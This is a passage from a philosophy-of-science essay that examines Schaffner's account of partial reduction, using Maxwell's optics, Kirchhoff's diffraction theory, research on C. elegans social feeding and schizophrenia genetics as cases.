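E is the electric field, H is the magnetic field, and ε and μ are constants that describe the material. The symbol ∇ × measures how a field circulates around a point, so the equations tell us that a change in either field goes with a circulation of the other. Combining them, and using the fact that there are no charges, gives

∇²E = με ∂²E/∂t²

This is the equation of a wave that travels at speed 1/√(με), which in empty space is about 300,000 kilometres per second, the speed of light. The bridge principle is then that light is such a wave, and the rest of the derivation can proceed.

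Take Snell's law, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material into another. Maxwell's equations require the electric field along the surface to match on the two sides, at every point and at every moment. That is possible only if the wave crests on both sides are equally far apart along the surface. If the crests are a distance λ₁ apart in the first material and the beam makes an angle θ₁ with the perpendicular, then their spacing along the surface is λ₁/sin θ₁. The spacing on the other side must be the same:

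λ₁/sin θ₁ = λ₂/sin θ₂

Wavelength is proportional to speed, and a material's refractive index n is the speed of light in empty space divided by its speed in the material. The equation therefore becomes

n₁ sin θ₁ = n₂ sin θ₂

which is Snell's law. A beam that enters water (n ≈ 1.33) from air at 45 degrees continues at about 32 degrees. By matching the strengths of the fields as well, a physicist can calculate how much of the light the surface reflects, and the results are the formulas that Augustin Fresnel had found decades before Maxwell.

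This comes close to what Nagel asked for, because it has a small set of laws, a deduction and a bridge principle that applies to every beam in every transparent material. Water and glass don't need separate statements, whereas Schaffner needed one for each pair of alleles.

Even so, Maxwell's theory does not give us all of optics. A prism separates colours because its refractive index is different for red and blue light, but the equations above treat ε as a constant and do not explain why it varies. Hendrik Lorentz explained the variation by adding a theory of electrons inside the material. Physicists also need quantum theory to explain how light knocks electrons out of metals, and special relativity to explain the optics of moving bodies. Explaining the whole subject therefore takes several theories, some of which replaced parts of the physics that Maxwell took for granted.

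### Where diffraction resisted

Diffraction is a different difficulty, because it falls within Maxwell's theory. When light passes through a small hole, it spreads out and forms bright and dark rings where we might expect a sharp shadow. According to Born and Wolf, in *Rigorous diffraction theory*, Maxwell's equations and the conditions at the surface of the obstacle make this a well-defined mathematical problem. The problem is much harder to solve than to state. Sommerfeld found an exact solution for a perfectly conducting screen with one straight edge. But in *Mathematical Theory of Diffraction* (1896, English translation 2004), he treated only the very simplest cases, because it seemed "hopeless from the start" to treat the problems of ordinary optics rigorously.

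For ordinary cases of diffraction, physicists use an approximation that Gustav Kirchhoff published in 1882, when he still thought of light as a wave in the aether. The physicist J. D. Jackson, quoted in Michigan State University lecture notes, wrote that all the standard diffraction calculations of classical optics depend on it.

Kirchhoff began with a theorem about waves of a single frequency. Draw any closed surface around a point P. The amplitude of the light at P, written U(P), then depends only on what the wave is doing at that surface:

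U(P) = (1/4π) ∮ [U ∂/∂n(e^{iks}/s) − (e^{iks}/s) ∂U/∂n] dS

Here s is the distance from P to a patch of the surface, k is 2π divided by the wavelength, and ∂/∂n is the rate of change at right angles to the surface. The integral adds up the contributions of all the patches. Kirchhoff chose a surface that runs across the hole, along the back of the screen, and around P in a very large arc.

To use the theorem, he needed the values of U and ∂U/∂n on that surface, which he did not know. He therefore assumed that the wave in the hole is the same as it would be without the screen, that U and ∂U/∂n are both zero on the back of the screen, and that the distant arc contributes nothing. This left an integral over the hole, which he could calculate.

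These assumptions contradict one another, although they look sensible, as Saatsi and Vickers explain in *Miraculous Success?* (2011). The value of U on the boundary already determines the wave, and ∂U/∂n with it, so Kirchhoff was not free to choose both. If both were zero on even a short stretch of the screen, U would have to be zero everywhere, and there would be no light to diffract. Physicists can remove the contradiction by keeping only one of the two assumptions about the back of the screen. But according to Maxwell's theory, Kirchhoff's assumptions are also badly wrong about how light behaves at the hole. His formula is nevertheless extremely accurate, provided the hole is several wavelengths wide and the source and observer are several wavelengths away from it.

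So physicists derive their formula for diffraction from assumptions that Maxwell's theory contradicts. Schaffner thought this illustrated GRR well, because the link to the older theory is a strong analogy rather than a strict deduction. Sarkar argues similarly in *Nagel on reduction* that philosophers should replace logical deduction in Nagel's model with a broader class of inferences that allow approximation.

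That may be right, but the word "analogy" hides an important difference between Kirchhoff's predictions, which are close to what Maxwell's theory would give, and his description of the light at the hole, which is not. The case would count as a successful reduction if similar predictions were enough, but not if the older theory also had to be roughly true. The bridge principles are a problem too, because even in optics some terms have no simple translation. Born and Wolf note that the early theories assumed a perfectly "black" obstacle, which absorbs all the light that falls on it, and it is hard to say what this corresponds to in Maxwell's theory.

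Still, these failures are much milder than the ones in biology. Wimsatt's complaint about "in principle" claims has less force here, since a physicist can write down the equations and boundary conditions for diffraction and, in the simplest cases, solve them. She can also measure how far an approximate formula is from an exact solution or an experiment. In his 2012 paper, Schaffner discusses defenders of Nagel who think nobody needs a general definition of analogy, and optics gives them some support. Here, numerical comparisons serve the purpose that Winther thought only a general measure of distance between theories could serve.

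In the paper where he used the word "myth", Schaffner also called optics an almost sweeping reduction and said that it fails only "at the margins". "Myth" is therefore a strong word for what happened in optics. His thesis is more convincing as a claim that such reductions are rare and incomplete than that they do not exist.

### Completed reductions with exceptions

In *Ernest Nagel and Reduction*, Schaffner suggested treating a partial reduction as a complete one with exceptions. For optics, this would mean stating both theories, giving the derivations that work, and listing what they leave out, such as the separation of colours by a prism. GRR could then describe both partial and complete reductions. In 1993 he had thought the causal-mechanical model described the partial ones better.

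He also added to GRR the condition that scientists must have stated their hypotheses and theories explicitly enough for someone to judge whether the reduction has succeeded. Nagel had asked for something like this in 1961, when he required the statements of a science to be explicit and to have meanings fixed by the discipline, but the later debate was mostly about derivability and connectability. Schaffner numbered Nagel's requirement zero, placing it before those two conditions.

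The condition matters because we cannot identify the exceptions to a reduction unless we know what the older theory claimed. Otherwise a defender can drop whatever parts of the older theory do not follow from the new one and call the rest a success. Sommerfeld's textbooks meet the condition easily. The operon theory probably does too, since Jacob and Monod ended their 1961 paper by gathering their conclusions into a model and stating its generalisations. But Schaffner's early claim about genetics does not, because he never wrote out the corrected version of classical genetics for anyone to check.

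The suggestion about exceptions works less well for biology than for optics. An exception is normally a departure from something that holds most of the time. If Kandel's work is a completed reduction of the snail's behaviour, then nearly everything the snail does is an exception. We could instead say that Kandel reduced only the strengthening of one reflex. There would then be few exceptions, but he would not have reduced a theory of snail behaviour. Whether a reduction counts as nearly complete depends on how narrowly we choose what it must explain, and neither the proposal nor the condition about explicitness includes a rule for choosing.

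### Did he change his mind?

At the Paris workshop, Schaffner remarked that GRR is more suited to fully axiomatised sciences, "of which there do not appear to be any". Faucher replied that Schaffner did, in a way, now regard his own model as a model of something that never happens, but that this was nothing new. Schaffner had always presented GRR as a rational reconstruction, a tidied-up version of what scientists establish by messier routes. Faucher thought it more plausible that Schaffner had become less optimistic. On this reading, Schaffner no longer expected systematic reductions in biology and medicine, and the causal-mechanical model is more adequate for the local ones that do occur. There was therefore little point in working on a model of reduction for sciences that nobody will ever complete.

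Faucher's reading fits the work from 1974 onwards but is too generous to the young Schaffner, who had also predicted that biologists would complete the reduction of genetics. By 2006 he no longer expected this, so he did change his mind about genetics.

Schaffner changed his mind about physics too, by his own account. He came to give more weight to the parts of optics that Maxwell's theory leaves out, though he had learned no new facts about the subject. In 2006 he cited his own 1972 book on nineteenth-century aether theories for the point that Fresnel himself needed several models to cover optics. Feyerabend and Thomas Kuhn had been pressing similar difficulties since the 1960s.

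But he did not give up the model. Six years after Faucher's reply he was using GRR to interpret diffraction and adding a condition to it, which suggests he still found it useful. Other philosophers were also turning to particular cases by then. Hüttemann and Love, in *Reduction*, trace the subject from a "layer-cake" picture, in which each science rests on the one below, to studies of concrete reductions in specific sciences. Schaffner still defended creeping reduction in his 2016 book *Behaving*, as summarised by New Books Network. In creeping reduction, biologists find mechanisms that span several levels and explain behaviour in one local area at a time.

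## What does a partial reduction contain?

Schaffner needed something other than a model of reduction to describe local explanations of this kind. He had noted in 1993 that writing out a patchy, interlevel explanation in the format of GRR makes the connections between the two vocabularies "bushy and complex". In the 2006 paper he therefore first asked what biologists put into a research article when they explain something, and then which of these explanations are reductive.

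Schaffner confined himself to explanations that use the theories and mechanisms a field accepts at the time. He left aside scientific revolutions, in which a field replaces one set of theories with another. His account has two components, field elements (FE) and a preferred causal model system (PCMS). He suggested pronouncing the combined abbreviations as "fee-pems".

### Rival explanations and a preferred one

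Schaffner uses "field" to mean roughly the main generalisations, mechanisms, experiments and theories that a standard textbook covers. His examples of such textbooks include Watson's *Molecular Biology of the Gene* and, in medicine, *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*. He thought a knowledgeable reader could list everything in such a book that biologists use to explain things, though he did not believe anyone had done so. Some entries in the list would be parts of others, and many would reappear in slightly different forms, so nobody could arrange them in a simple hierarchy.

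The field elements are the part of this material that biologists select when they write a research article. They include the background that the biologists expect readers to know and the rival explanations that they consider possible. Schaffner compared these explanations to a differential diagnosis, a doctor's list of the diseases that might account for a patient's symptoms. The biologists then rank the explanations, roughly from best to worst. Schaffner described the ranking as a kind of inductive logic, in which evidence makes an explanation more or less plausible without proving it. He gave no rules for it in this paper, so we can use his account to describe how biologists rank explanations, but not to check whether they have ranked them well.

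The preferred causal model system is the favoured candidate, worked out in detail as a specific, idealised causal model. It can be as simple as a Punnett square, a small grid that shows how parents' alleles can combine. A student can use one to explain why a child of one parent with Huntington's disease usually has a one-in-two chance of inheriting it. A more complicated example is Kandel's diagram of the synapse that strengthens when a sea snail receives a shock.

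Every such model contains general assumptions. In the operon model, one of them is that a sugar combines with the repressor, which then binds less tightly to the DNA. Most are like this one, a statement about what causes what, without numbers. Only in fairly rare cases are they formulas, such as the Nernst equation, which gives the voltage across a cell membrane at which as much of an ion flows in as flows out:

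E = (RT/zF) ln(c₁/c₂)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the concentrations of the ion outside and inside the cell, z is its charge, T is the temperature, and R and F are physical constants. If potassium is twenty times as concentrated inside a cell as outside, the voltage at body temperature is about −80 millivolts.

The Nernst equation applies to many kinds of cell and ion, but most of the assumptions in a PCMS apply much more narrowly. Schaffner stressed that they may hold only for a family, a population, a strain or a species, though some hold for all mammals. Biologists who work out a model in one laboratory strain expect it to apply to similar systems, but have to find out by experiment how similar those systems must be.

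Schaffner also stated this more formally, using the semantic approach of his 1993 book. Let G₁ to Gₙ be the model's assumptions, each of which ascribes causal properties to such things as receptors and neurons. The model is then their conjunction:

G₁ ∧ G₂ ∧ … ∧ Gₙ

where ∧ means "and". This defines a kind of system, and it is a further claim, which may be false, that the worms on a particular laboratory plate satisfy all the assumptions. If they do, the model explains whatever behaviour follows from it.

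Taken strictly, this would almost never happen. Schaffner held that biologists always idealise these models to some extent, so a real worm will violate at least one assumption. He therefore required the worm to match the model only in its "relevant aspects". This again raises the question of how close the match must be. The question is easier to answer here, because biologists can often find out whether an aspect is relevant by changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

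The account also requires the model to represent a causal process, in which earlier events bring about later ones. A biologist can deduce what the system will do if the causes always produce their effects, but she needs statistics if they only make the effects more likely.

### The three conditions

To count as a partial reduction, an explanation must also meet Schaffner's three conditions, which concern the parts, the larger-scale outcome and the statements that connect them. The features described so far are not enough to make an explanation reductive. An economist who explains what people buy by their motives may also have a preferred model and rival models to consider.

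The first condition requires that the parts belong to the organism and that scientists can separate them from one another, at least partly. Schaffner took the idea of partial separability from Herbert Simon and Wimsatt. In a partly decomposable system, what happens inside each part depends mostly on that part, so scientists can learn about one part without first understanding all the others. If everything in a worm depended equally on everything else, disabling one gene would change the whole animal and reveal little about what the gene does.

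Schaffner drew the conditions from Kandel's explanations of learning in the sea snail, which he already regarded as successful partial reductions. We therefore need to see how well the conditions fit a case he did not use.

### The worm's nervous system

For that case he returned to *C. elegans*, where he had found that genes and behaviours are mostly related many-to-many. The worm has about 19,000 genes. Biologists sort its 302 neurons into 118 classes with short names such as ASH and ADL. Besides synapses, the neurons have about 700 gap junctions, which join two cells directly, and about 2,000 junctions with muscle cells. About 85% of the synapses are the same from one worm to the next. That figure rests on little evidence, because anatomists had sliced up and examined only two or three worms, as the biologist Mario de Bono pointed out to Schaffner.

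The neurons hardly vary from worm to worm, so a biologist can remove ASH from many worms and know that she has removed the same cells each time. Biologists write worm gene names in lowercase and protein names in capitals. For example, the gene *npr-1* codes for the protein NPR-1.

### One gene and two ways of feeding

Most laboratories that study the worm use a strain called N2. When N2 worms reach a lawn of bacteria, they slow down, spread out and feed alone. Worms of many wild strains keep moving quickly, gather at the border where the bacteria are thickest, and burrow into the jelly. They also form clumps that can contain hundreds of animals, according to *Select Neuropeptides and their G-Protein Coupled Receptors*. Biologists call N2 a solitary feeder and these wild strains social feeders.

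De Bono and Bargmann (1998), in *Natural variation in a neuropeptide Y receptor homolog modifies social behavior*, traced the difference in social behavior to the gene *npr-1*. The gene encodes NPR-1, a receptor, which is a protein that changes what a cell does when a particular molecule binds to it. Potter and Luo (2003), in *Food for thought*, describe how the work proceeded.

N2 worms normally feed alone. The research began with a search for N2 mutants that fed socially, which found several in which a mutation had disabled *npr-1*. Disabling a gene cannot supply a missing part, so N2 worms must already have everything that social feeding requires, and NPR-1 must normally suppress the behaviour.

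A gene that changes behaviour in the laboratory may play no part in the differences between wild strains. De Bono and Bargmann therefore compared *npr-1* across many strains. Every solitary strain, wherever it came from, had the amino acid valine at position 215 of the protein, and every social strain had phenylalanine there. The two versions, called 215V and 215F, differ by one letter of DNA.

This was only a correlation, because strains that differ at one position usually differ at many others. De Bono and Bargmann put the 215V version into a wild social strain, and the worms became solitary, so this difference alone was enough to change how they fed. Adding 215F to N2 did not make the worms social, so 215V is dominant in the same sense as the red-eye allele in Morgan's flies.

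The failure of 215F to change N2 could mean that 215F does nothing or that it does the same thing as 215V less effectively. Potter and Luo report evidence for the second explanation. Worms that produced unusually large amounts of 215F became more solitary, to about the same degree as worms that produced a small amount of 215V. Social strains therefore seem to have a weak version of the receptor rather than one that actively causes clumping.

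This looked like an exception to the many-to-many pattern, with one gene controlling one type of behaviour. But de Bono and Bargmann had found only that the gene makes the difference in behaviour, not how. They proposed several models of the mechanism but had no preferred model, in Schaffner's terms. They wrote that choosing between the models would require identifying the cells in which *npr-1* acts and the source of the molecules that bind to the receptor.

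### Why the worms gather

De Bono, Tobin and colleagues (2002), in *Social feeding in Caenorhabditis elegans is induced by neurons*, investigated why worms without NPR-1 gather to feed. They started with these *npr-1* mutants and looked for a second mutation that would make the worms feed alone. If disabling another gene stops the gathering, the gathering depends on that gene.

Two of the genes they found were *osm-9* and *ocr-2*. Their proteins probably form a channel that lets charged particles into sensory neurons, and it resembles the one vertebrates use to detect the hot ingredient of chilli peppers. When either gene was defective, significantly more of the worms fed alone. So worms that lack NPR-1 must also sense something in order to gather.

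Researchers could not tell from the channel what the neurons sense, because worms need both of its proteins, OSM-9 and OCR-2, for smell, touch and several other senses, according to *Combinatorial expression of TRPV channel proteins defines their sensory functions*. The same study suggests what the channel does. In neurons that make both proteins, they are found together in the cilia, the hair-like endings that detect stimuli. In neurons that make only OSM-9, it stays in the cell body and helps the neuron adapt to a continuing stimulus. Social feeding requires OCR-2 as well as OSM-9, so it probably depends on detection rather than adaptation.

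Experiments on two more genes narrowed down the stimulus. Worms need *odr-4* and *odr-8* to get certain chemical receptors into their cilia, and mutations in either gene also disrupted social feeding. If the worms were responding only to touch, losing chemical receptors should have made no difference.

To find the neurons involved, the researchers next used a fluorescent protein to see where the genes were active. *Ocr-2* and *osm-9* are active together in six pairs of neurons, including ASH and ADL, so the researchers restored OCR-2 in one type at a time. Social feeding returned only when they restored it in ASH or ADL.

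They also killed neurons with a laser. Worms that lost both ASH and ADL became solitary, while worms that kept either one continued to feed socially. A mutant lacks a working gene in all its cells throughout its life, so it might behave differently because it developed abnormally or because some other neuron is faulty. The laser destroys the chosen neurons without changing any genes, which makes those explanations much less likely. The experiment also shows that removing one part at a time can be misleading. If the researchers had killed only ASH, they would have seen social feeding continue and might have concluded that ASH plays no role in it.

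Biologists already knew that the neurons ASH and ADL make worms avoid harmful things, so de Bono and colleagues concluded that social feeding is probably a response to noxious chemicals. Experiments with food suggested that the bacteria were the source. Social worms did not clump without food, even when they could not disperse. They clumped on every kind of bacteria tested if the bacteria had grown on the standard laboratory medium, but much less if the bacteria had grown on simple carbon sources. So neither the presence of other worms nor the presence of bacteria is enough, and the stimulus is more likely something that bacteria produce under some conditions.

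Schaffner found the rival explanations scattered through the 2002 article. One involved the dauer pheromone, a substance worms release that can make young larvae dormant. Another was that the mutations reduce production of the stimulus rather than its detection. The genes' known functions favour detection, since worms use these genes to sense chemicals. De Bono and his coworkers ranked these rivals below the explanation they adopted.

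The gene *osm-3* complicated the explanation. Worms need it for the proper development of 26 sensory neurons with cilia. When the researchers disabled *osm-3* in solitary worms with mutations in *npr-1* and either *ocr-2* or *odr-4*, the worms became social again. This counts against any model in which sensory neurons only promote social feeding, since we might then expect worms without *osm-3* to sense less and clump less. At least one of the neurons that depend on *osm-3* seems to suppress social feeding. The researchers did not know which one, and they labelled it XXX.

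Schaffner described the reasoning in these experiments as a textbook case of finding causes. It mostly follows the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one factor. Many of the results were matters of degree, so the researchers also used Mill's method of concomitant variation, checking whether more of one thing went with more of another.

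### How far the model reaches

De Bono and his coworkers presented their conclusions in a diagram, which Schaffner took as his example of a PCMS. Unpleasant stimuli from the food activate ASH and ADL by way of the OCR-2/OSM-9 channel, and these neurons promote social feeding. When ASH and ADL are inactive, XXX suppresses it. If we treat the results as all-or-nothing, we can summarise the model in one rule for worms that lack NPR-1 and are on a lawn of bacteria:

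social feeding ↔ (ASH or ADL is active) or (XXX is inactive)

The rule gives the right result for worms that have lost both ASH and ADL, for worms that have lost only one of them, and for worms that became social again when *osm-3* was disabled as well. The *odr-4* mutants are harder to fit. They still have ASH, which can support social feeding without ADL, so the mutation should make them solitary only if ASH needs ODR-4 too. Yet when the researchers restored ODR-4 in particular neurons, only restoring it in ADL brought back social feeding. They are suitably cautious in the legend to their diagram, writing that ODR-4 "may act in ADL".

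The rule also fails for N2, the most common laboratory strain. An N2 worm with a defective *osm-3* gene should have an inactive XXX, but *Regulation of hyperoxia-induced social behaviour in Pristionchus pacificus nematodes* notes that such mutants do not feed socially. The strong version of NPR-1 in N2 keeps them solitary anyway. That paper is about a different nematode, *Pristionchus pacificus*, in which signals that depend on the cilia are the main thing that stops natural strains from clumping. In *C. elegans*, biologists could detect such suppression only after disabling *npr-1* and one of the other genes.

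Schaffner had these limits in mind when he wrote that a generalisation may hold only for a strain or a species. *Variation in Social Feeding Behaviors and Interactions Among Caenorhabditis Nematodes* points out that wild strains of *C. elegans* differ surprisingly widely in how socially they feed, so there is a lot to explain even within the species. Biologists extend the findings to other animals by looking for similar parts. For example, NPR-1 resembles a family of receptors that affect feeding in other species, and the channel belongs to a family that vertebrates also have. Such resemblances suggest where to look for a similar mechanism, but biologists still need to do experiments on each animal.

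### Reductive and non-reductive

Schaffner called the explanation both reductive and non-reductive. The reason is easiest to see if we separate the parts of the model by level:

| Part of the model | Level | Known in 2002? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant substance from the bacteria | Molecular | No |
| OCR-2/OSM-9 channel | Molecular | Genes known, channel inferred |
| Chemical receptors that ODR-4 helps to place | Molecular | No |
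| ASH and ADL | Cellular | Yes |
| XXX | Cellular | No |
| Clumping on the lawn | Behaviour of a group | Observed directly |

The explanation easily meets his first two conditions. Proteins and neurons are parts of a worm, and biologists can disable many of them separately. Clumping happens on a larger scale, since it takes more than one worm.

The third condition requires connecting statements. Some of these are causal, such as the statement that activity in ASH and ADL leads to clumping. Schaffner also gave two identities: social feeding is clumping, and the unpleasant stimulus is (probably) a bacterial odour. The identities are much less impressive than those he had wanted for genetics. "Social feeding is clumping" connects two descriptions of behaviour, neither of them molecular. The identity about the odour would connect a stimulus to a chemical, but nobody had identified the chemical.

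The 1998 experiments provide a better example, because the social version of *npr-1* is a DNA sequence with a particular letter in a particular place. This statement is a bridge principle of the kind Schaffner defended in the 1970s. It also avoids the objection to his analysis of dominance, since it only has to cover one gene.

He also called the explanation non-reductive, for several reasons. Some of its parts were unknown, and it compares two kinds of behaviour only roughly, with no equations for deriving what a worm will do. Later research might change both. A third reason is that the model refers to whole neurons, which would probably remain true even if biologists knew every molecule in them. In the laser experiment, the worms that clumped differed from the others by whole cells, so an explanation of why only some clumped has to mention the cells or describe them at enormous length.

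Schaffner also pointed out that the researchers intervened mostly above the molecular level. They selected worms by how they fed, spread them on plates and burned away neurons. This seems a weak reason, because the methods scientists use to test an explanation need not determine what it is about. A physicist can measure the pressure of a gas with an ordinary gauge and still explain that pressure in terms of molecules.

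His remaining reason was that the model doesn't cover all cases of social and solitary feeding. Coates and deBono reported in a companion article, *Antagonistic pathways in neurons exposed to the body fluid regulate social feeding* (2002), that the solitary version of NPR-1 acts in other neurons, AQR, PQR and URX, which touch the fluid inside the worm's body. Suppressing the activity of these neurons with an overactive potassium channel also suppressed social feeding.

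This gap is more serious than Schaffner's description suggests. He wrote that the explanation is meant to account for the difference between social and solitary feeding, and in the wild strains that difference comes from NPR-1. But NPR-1 has no role in the model he chose, and *npr-1* appears in the model's legend only to identify the worms in a photograph. The model can explain why worms without NPR-1 gather and why they stop when they lose ASH and ADL, but it cannot by itself explain why a wild social strain feeds differently from N2. That requires the 1998 experiments and the work on AQR, PQR and URX.

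Schaffner had a way to make this distinction. In a note on how biologists compare explanations, he cited the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's suggestion that we ask why a thing is in one state rather than another, such as why a circuit is off rather than on. We can ask why a worm is social rather than solitary by comparing it with a worm of another strain or with one of the same strain that has lost some neurons. The answers involve different parts of the animal, and in 2002 nobody knew how those parts work together. In 2003, Potter and Luo suggested that ASH and ADL might release the molecules that act on NPR-1 in the other neurons, and left the idea for others to test.

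## Have the partial explanations joined up since?

In 2002 biologists had two partial explanations of social feeding in worms but no account of how they fitted together. One involved the sensory neurons ASH and ADL, and the other the receptor NPR-1 in the neurons AQR, PQR and URX. If biology advances by accumulating partial explanations, later research should have connected them.

Schizophrenia is a second test case. In *Behaving*, his 2016 book on genetics and behaviour, Schaffner devoted a chapter to it as a model of how geneticists study human beings. Three other chapters use worms to show how hard it is to link genes to behaviour. According to Simkulet's review of the book, Schaffner judged the field's achievements modest but saw reason for optimism about future discoveries.

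### What the worms avoid

The 2002 model did not identify what the worms gather to avoid. Within two years biologists had found that it was mainly oxygen. Air is 21% oxygen, but *C. elegans* prefers 5–10%, according to McGrath, Rockman and colleagues (2009), in *Quantitative Mapping of a Digenic Behavioral Trait Implicates Globin Variation*. Bacteria use up oxygen, so the level is lower at the thick border of a bacterial lawn, and lower still inside a clump of worms. This explains why the same worms both clump and gather at the border. It also explains why the neurons AQR, PQR and URX matter, since they respond to rising oxygen.

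The discovery both filled a gap in the 2002 model and corrected it. In the model, the stimulus acts on ASH and ADL, but oxygen acts mainly on the other three neurons, so the role of ASH and ADL was now unclear.

### RMG as a hub

In 2009 Evan Macosko, Cornelia Bargmann and their colleagues found that the two explanations meet in RMG, a pair of neurons with gap junctions to URX, ASH and ADL, and also to ASK, which detects the pheromones of other worms. According to Rockefeller University's *Research defines neurons that control sociability in worms*, social worms no longer gathered after the researchers killed RMG with a laser. The researchers called the arrangement a hub-and-spoke circuit, with RMG as the hub.

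RMG also affects how worms respond to one another. *Multimodal sensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2018) reports that an active RMG strengthens ASK's response to pheromones, and that social worms approach pheromones at concentrations that repel solitary ones. NPR-1 acts mainly in RMG, and the N2 version of the receptor suppresses the circuit. The gene from the 1998 experiments and the sensory neurons from 2002 therefore influence the same cells.

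Bargmann described RMG as "the world's simplest social brain", in which the worm decides whether to join others. Later experiments suggest that RMG has a less specific role, putting the worm into an aroused state rather than determining what it does. In *Decoding a neural circuit controlling global animal state in C. elegans* (2015), Laurent, Soltesz and colleagues put a light-sensitive channel into RMG in worms that lacked NPR-1 and kept the worms in 7% oxygen. Under blue light, the worms moved forward quickly and kept going, as they would in 21% oxygen. The light had this effect even after the researchers had killed URX, AQR and PQR. RMG's activity followed the oxygen level and did not change when a worm reversed.

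The same experiments showed what comes before and after RMG. Killing URX abolished RMG's response to oxygen. Preventing RMG from releasing any signalling molecules left the worms sluggish at every oxygen level. Interfering only with its neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins, made the worms speed up much less in high oxygen.

Laurent and colleagues found that worms clump as before when ASK is killed, which contradicts part of the 2009 model. ASK had seemed essential because worms without a channel protein called TAX-4 do not clump, and restoring the protein in URX and ASK restores clumping. Laurent and colleagues suggest that a neuron without the channel may do more harm than a dead one because it is still connected to RMG and may drain current from it.

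ASH and ADL may work in a similar way. Laurent and colleagues found that restoring the OCR-2 channel in either neuron brings clumping back, as it had in 2002, even if a toxin stops the neuron from releasing transmitter. So the neuron may help just by not draining RMG. But this is hard to reconcile with the 2002 laser experiment, where killing both neurons stopped the clumping, even though dead neurons should not drain RMG either. Laurent and colleagues also killed both neurons and found that the worms still sped up in high oxygen, but this tested speed rather than clumping, so it does not resolve the conflict.

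The hub model also relied on gap junctions that biologists knew mostly from electron micrographs. Jang, Levy and colleagues (2017), in *Dissection of neuronal gap junction circuits that regulate social behavior*, disabled 21 of the worm's 25 predicted gap-junction genes, one at a time, in worms without NPR-1. Losing *unc-9* or *unc-7* strongly reduced clumping, but worms without these genes also move badly, which might by itself keep them apart. The researchers therefore removed *unc-9* from RMG and only a few other cells. These worms moved normally but still clumped less, which is good evidence that RMG works through its gap junctions.

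### The solitary worm as a laboratory mutant

While some biologists worked out the mechanism, others discovered that the field had been wrong to treat social and solitary feeding as natural variants, as de Bono and Bargmann had done. McGrath and colleagues checked *npr-1* in 203 strains from around the world, and only 13 had N2's version.

Those 13 also looked suspiciously like laboratory strains. Nine matched N2 at at least 1,453 of 1,454 DNA markers, whereas other wild strains differed from N2 at 358 markers on average. The other four looked like crosses between N2 and Bergerac, another strain that laboratories had kept for decades. Nine of the 13 came from around Pasadena, but none of the 55 more recent strains from there had N2's version. The supposedly wild solitary worms may well have been N2 or its descendants that had contaminated other laboratory samples.

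A strain called LSJ1 helps date the mutation. It comes from the Californian laboratory that kept N2's ancestors and matches N2 at all but one marker, but it has the usual wild version of *npr-1*. N2's version therefore probably arose after the two lines separated. Zhao, Long and colleagues, in *Changes to social feeding behaviors are not sufficient for fitness gains* (2018), date the mutation to between 1957 and 1969, the year biologists could first preserve a strain unchanged by freezing worms.

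This weakens part of de Bono and Bargmann's evidence. The solitary strains all carried N2's version of the gene, and each had looked like an independent confirmation. If all those strains descended from N2, they were closer to one observation counted several times. The experiments adding the gene to worms are unaffected, because they do not depend on where the variant came from.

But the discovery changes what the gene explains. Clumping occurs in all wild isolates of *C. elegans*, according to *Regulation of hyperoxia-induced social behaviour in Pristionchus pacificus nematodes*, so there are few if any naturally solitary worms to explain. Wild worms have the normal version of the receptor and N2's is overactive, although the early experiments seemed to show that the wild version was weak. The research on *npr-1* therefore explains how a laboratory strain lost a behaviour that its wild relatives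 still have.

Other genes also affect how much worms clump. *Long-range regulatory polymorphisms affecting a GABA receptor constitute a quantitative trait locus* (2012) traced some of the variation to DNA that regulates a receptor for GABA, a common transmitter. McGrath and colleagues found a second laboratory mutation in N2, in *glb-5*, a gene that acts in the oxygen-sensing neurons. URX responds to a small rise in oxygen, from 20% to 21%, only in worms with the wild version of *glb-5*. Among worms with the wild *npr-1*, those with N2's *glb-5* clump more, whereas N2's *npr-1* mutation almost abolishes clumping.

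McGrath and colleagues suggested that solitary worms had prospered in laboratories partly because researchers find it easier to pick up a lone worm. Zhao and colleagues tested this by making N2 compete with worms that had the wild versions of both genes. They washed the worms onto new plates so that nobody chose which ones to transfer. N2's relative fitness was about 1.3, meaning its numbers grew by roughly 30% per generation relative to its rivals. N2 kept its advantage in low oxygen, where the two strains behaved alike. N2 worms eat more, mature faster and produce more sperm, so solitary feeding seems to be a side effect of mutations that spread for other reasons.

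### A signal from the gut

The newest work extends the explanation beyond the nervous system. Calabro and Peters (2026), in *Gap junctional communication in the intestine affects social feeding behavior*, noticed that some well-fed mutants were clumping. The mutants lack a working copy of *inx-16*, a gap-junction gene that helps a wave of calcium pass along the intestine. In well-fed worms, the wave occurs every 45 to 55 seconds and triggers defecation.

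About 15% of the mutants were in contact with other worms, compared with almost none of the N2 worms and about 80% of the worms without NPR-1. Calabro and Peters then combined the mutation with others and found that *inx-16* interacts with *npr-1* and with *flp-21*, the gene for a molecule that activates NPR-1. They concluded that signals from the gut influence whether worms feed together. The effect is fairly small, but it adds the gut to an explanation that had consisted mostly of genes and neurons.

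Biologists now have a connected account that runs from oxygen through URX and RMG to movement. They reached it by revising the earlier explanations as well as adding to them, and it covers only related behaviours in one species. Bargmann thought that hub-and-spoke circuits might coordinate behaviour in other species too, but the pattern has no fixed function even in *C. elegans*, so knowing that neurons form a hub and spokes is not enough to tell how they work together. Laurent and colleagues compare RMG with a similar-looking circuit that pools signals from several neurons, which lets the worm respond to a gentle touch on the nose. RMG, by contrast, can arouse the worm without ASK, or without both ASH and ADL.

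### Schizophrenia and its 287 loci

Geneticists cannot breed people or remove their neurons, so they study schizophrenia mostly by comparing large groups. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of people with and without a disorder at a million or more positions to find variants that are more common in one group. Testing that many positions at the usual threshold of p < 0.05 would produce thousands of false positives, so researchers require p < 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. They call a region that passes this test a locus.

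A 2014 study of 36,989 patients and 113,075 controls reported 108 loci. A later study of 76,755 patients and 243,649 controls raised the number to 287, and *Genetic Variants from Large Cohorts and Familial Studies Implicate Common Mechanisms* still gave that number in 2026.

These loci account for only a small part of the variation. Heritability is the proportion of the differences among people in a population that is due to genetic differences. Twin studies put the heritability of schizophrenia at about 80%, according to *Mapping the cellular etiology of schizophrenia and complex brain phenotypes* (2025). But *Deciphering the shared genetic architecture between schizophrenia and suicide attempt* (2026) estimates that common variants together account for only 21% of the variation in liability, the underlying risk that researchers assume everyone has to some degree. That figure includes many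 variants that no study has identified individually because their effects are too small, so the 287 loci must explain less than 21%.

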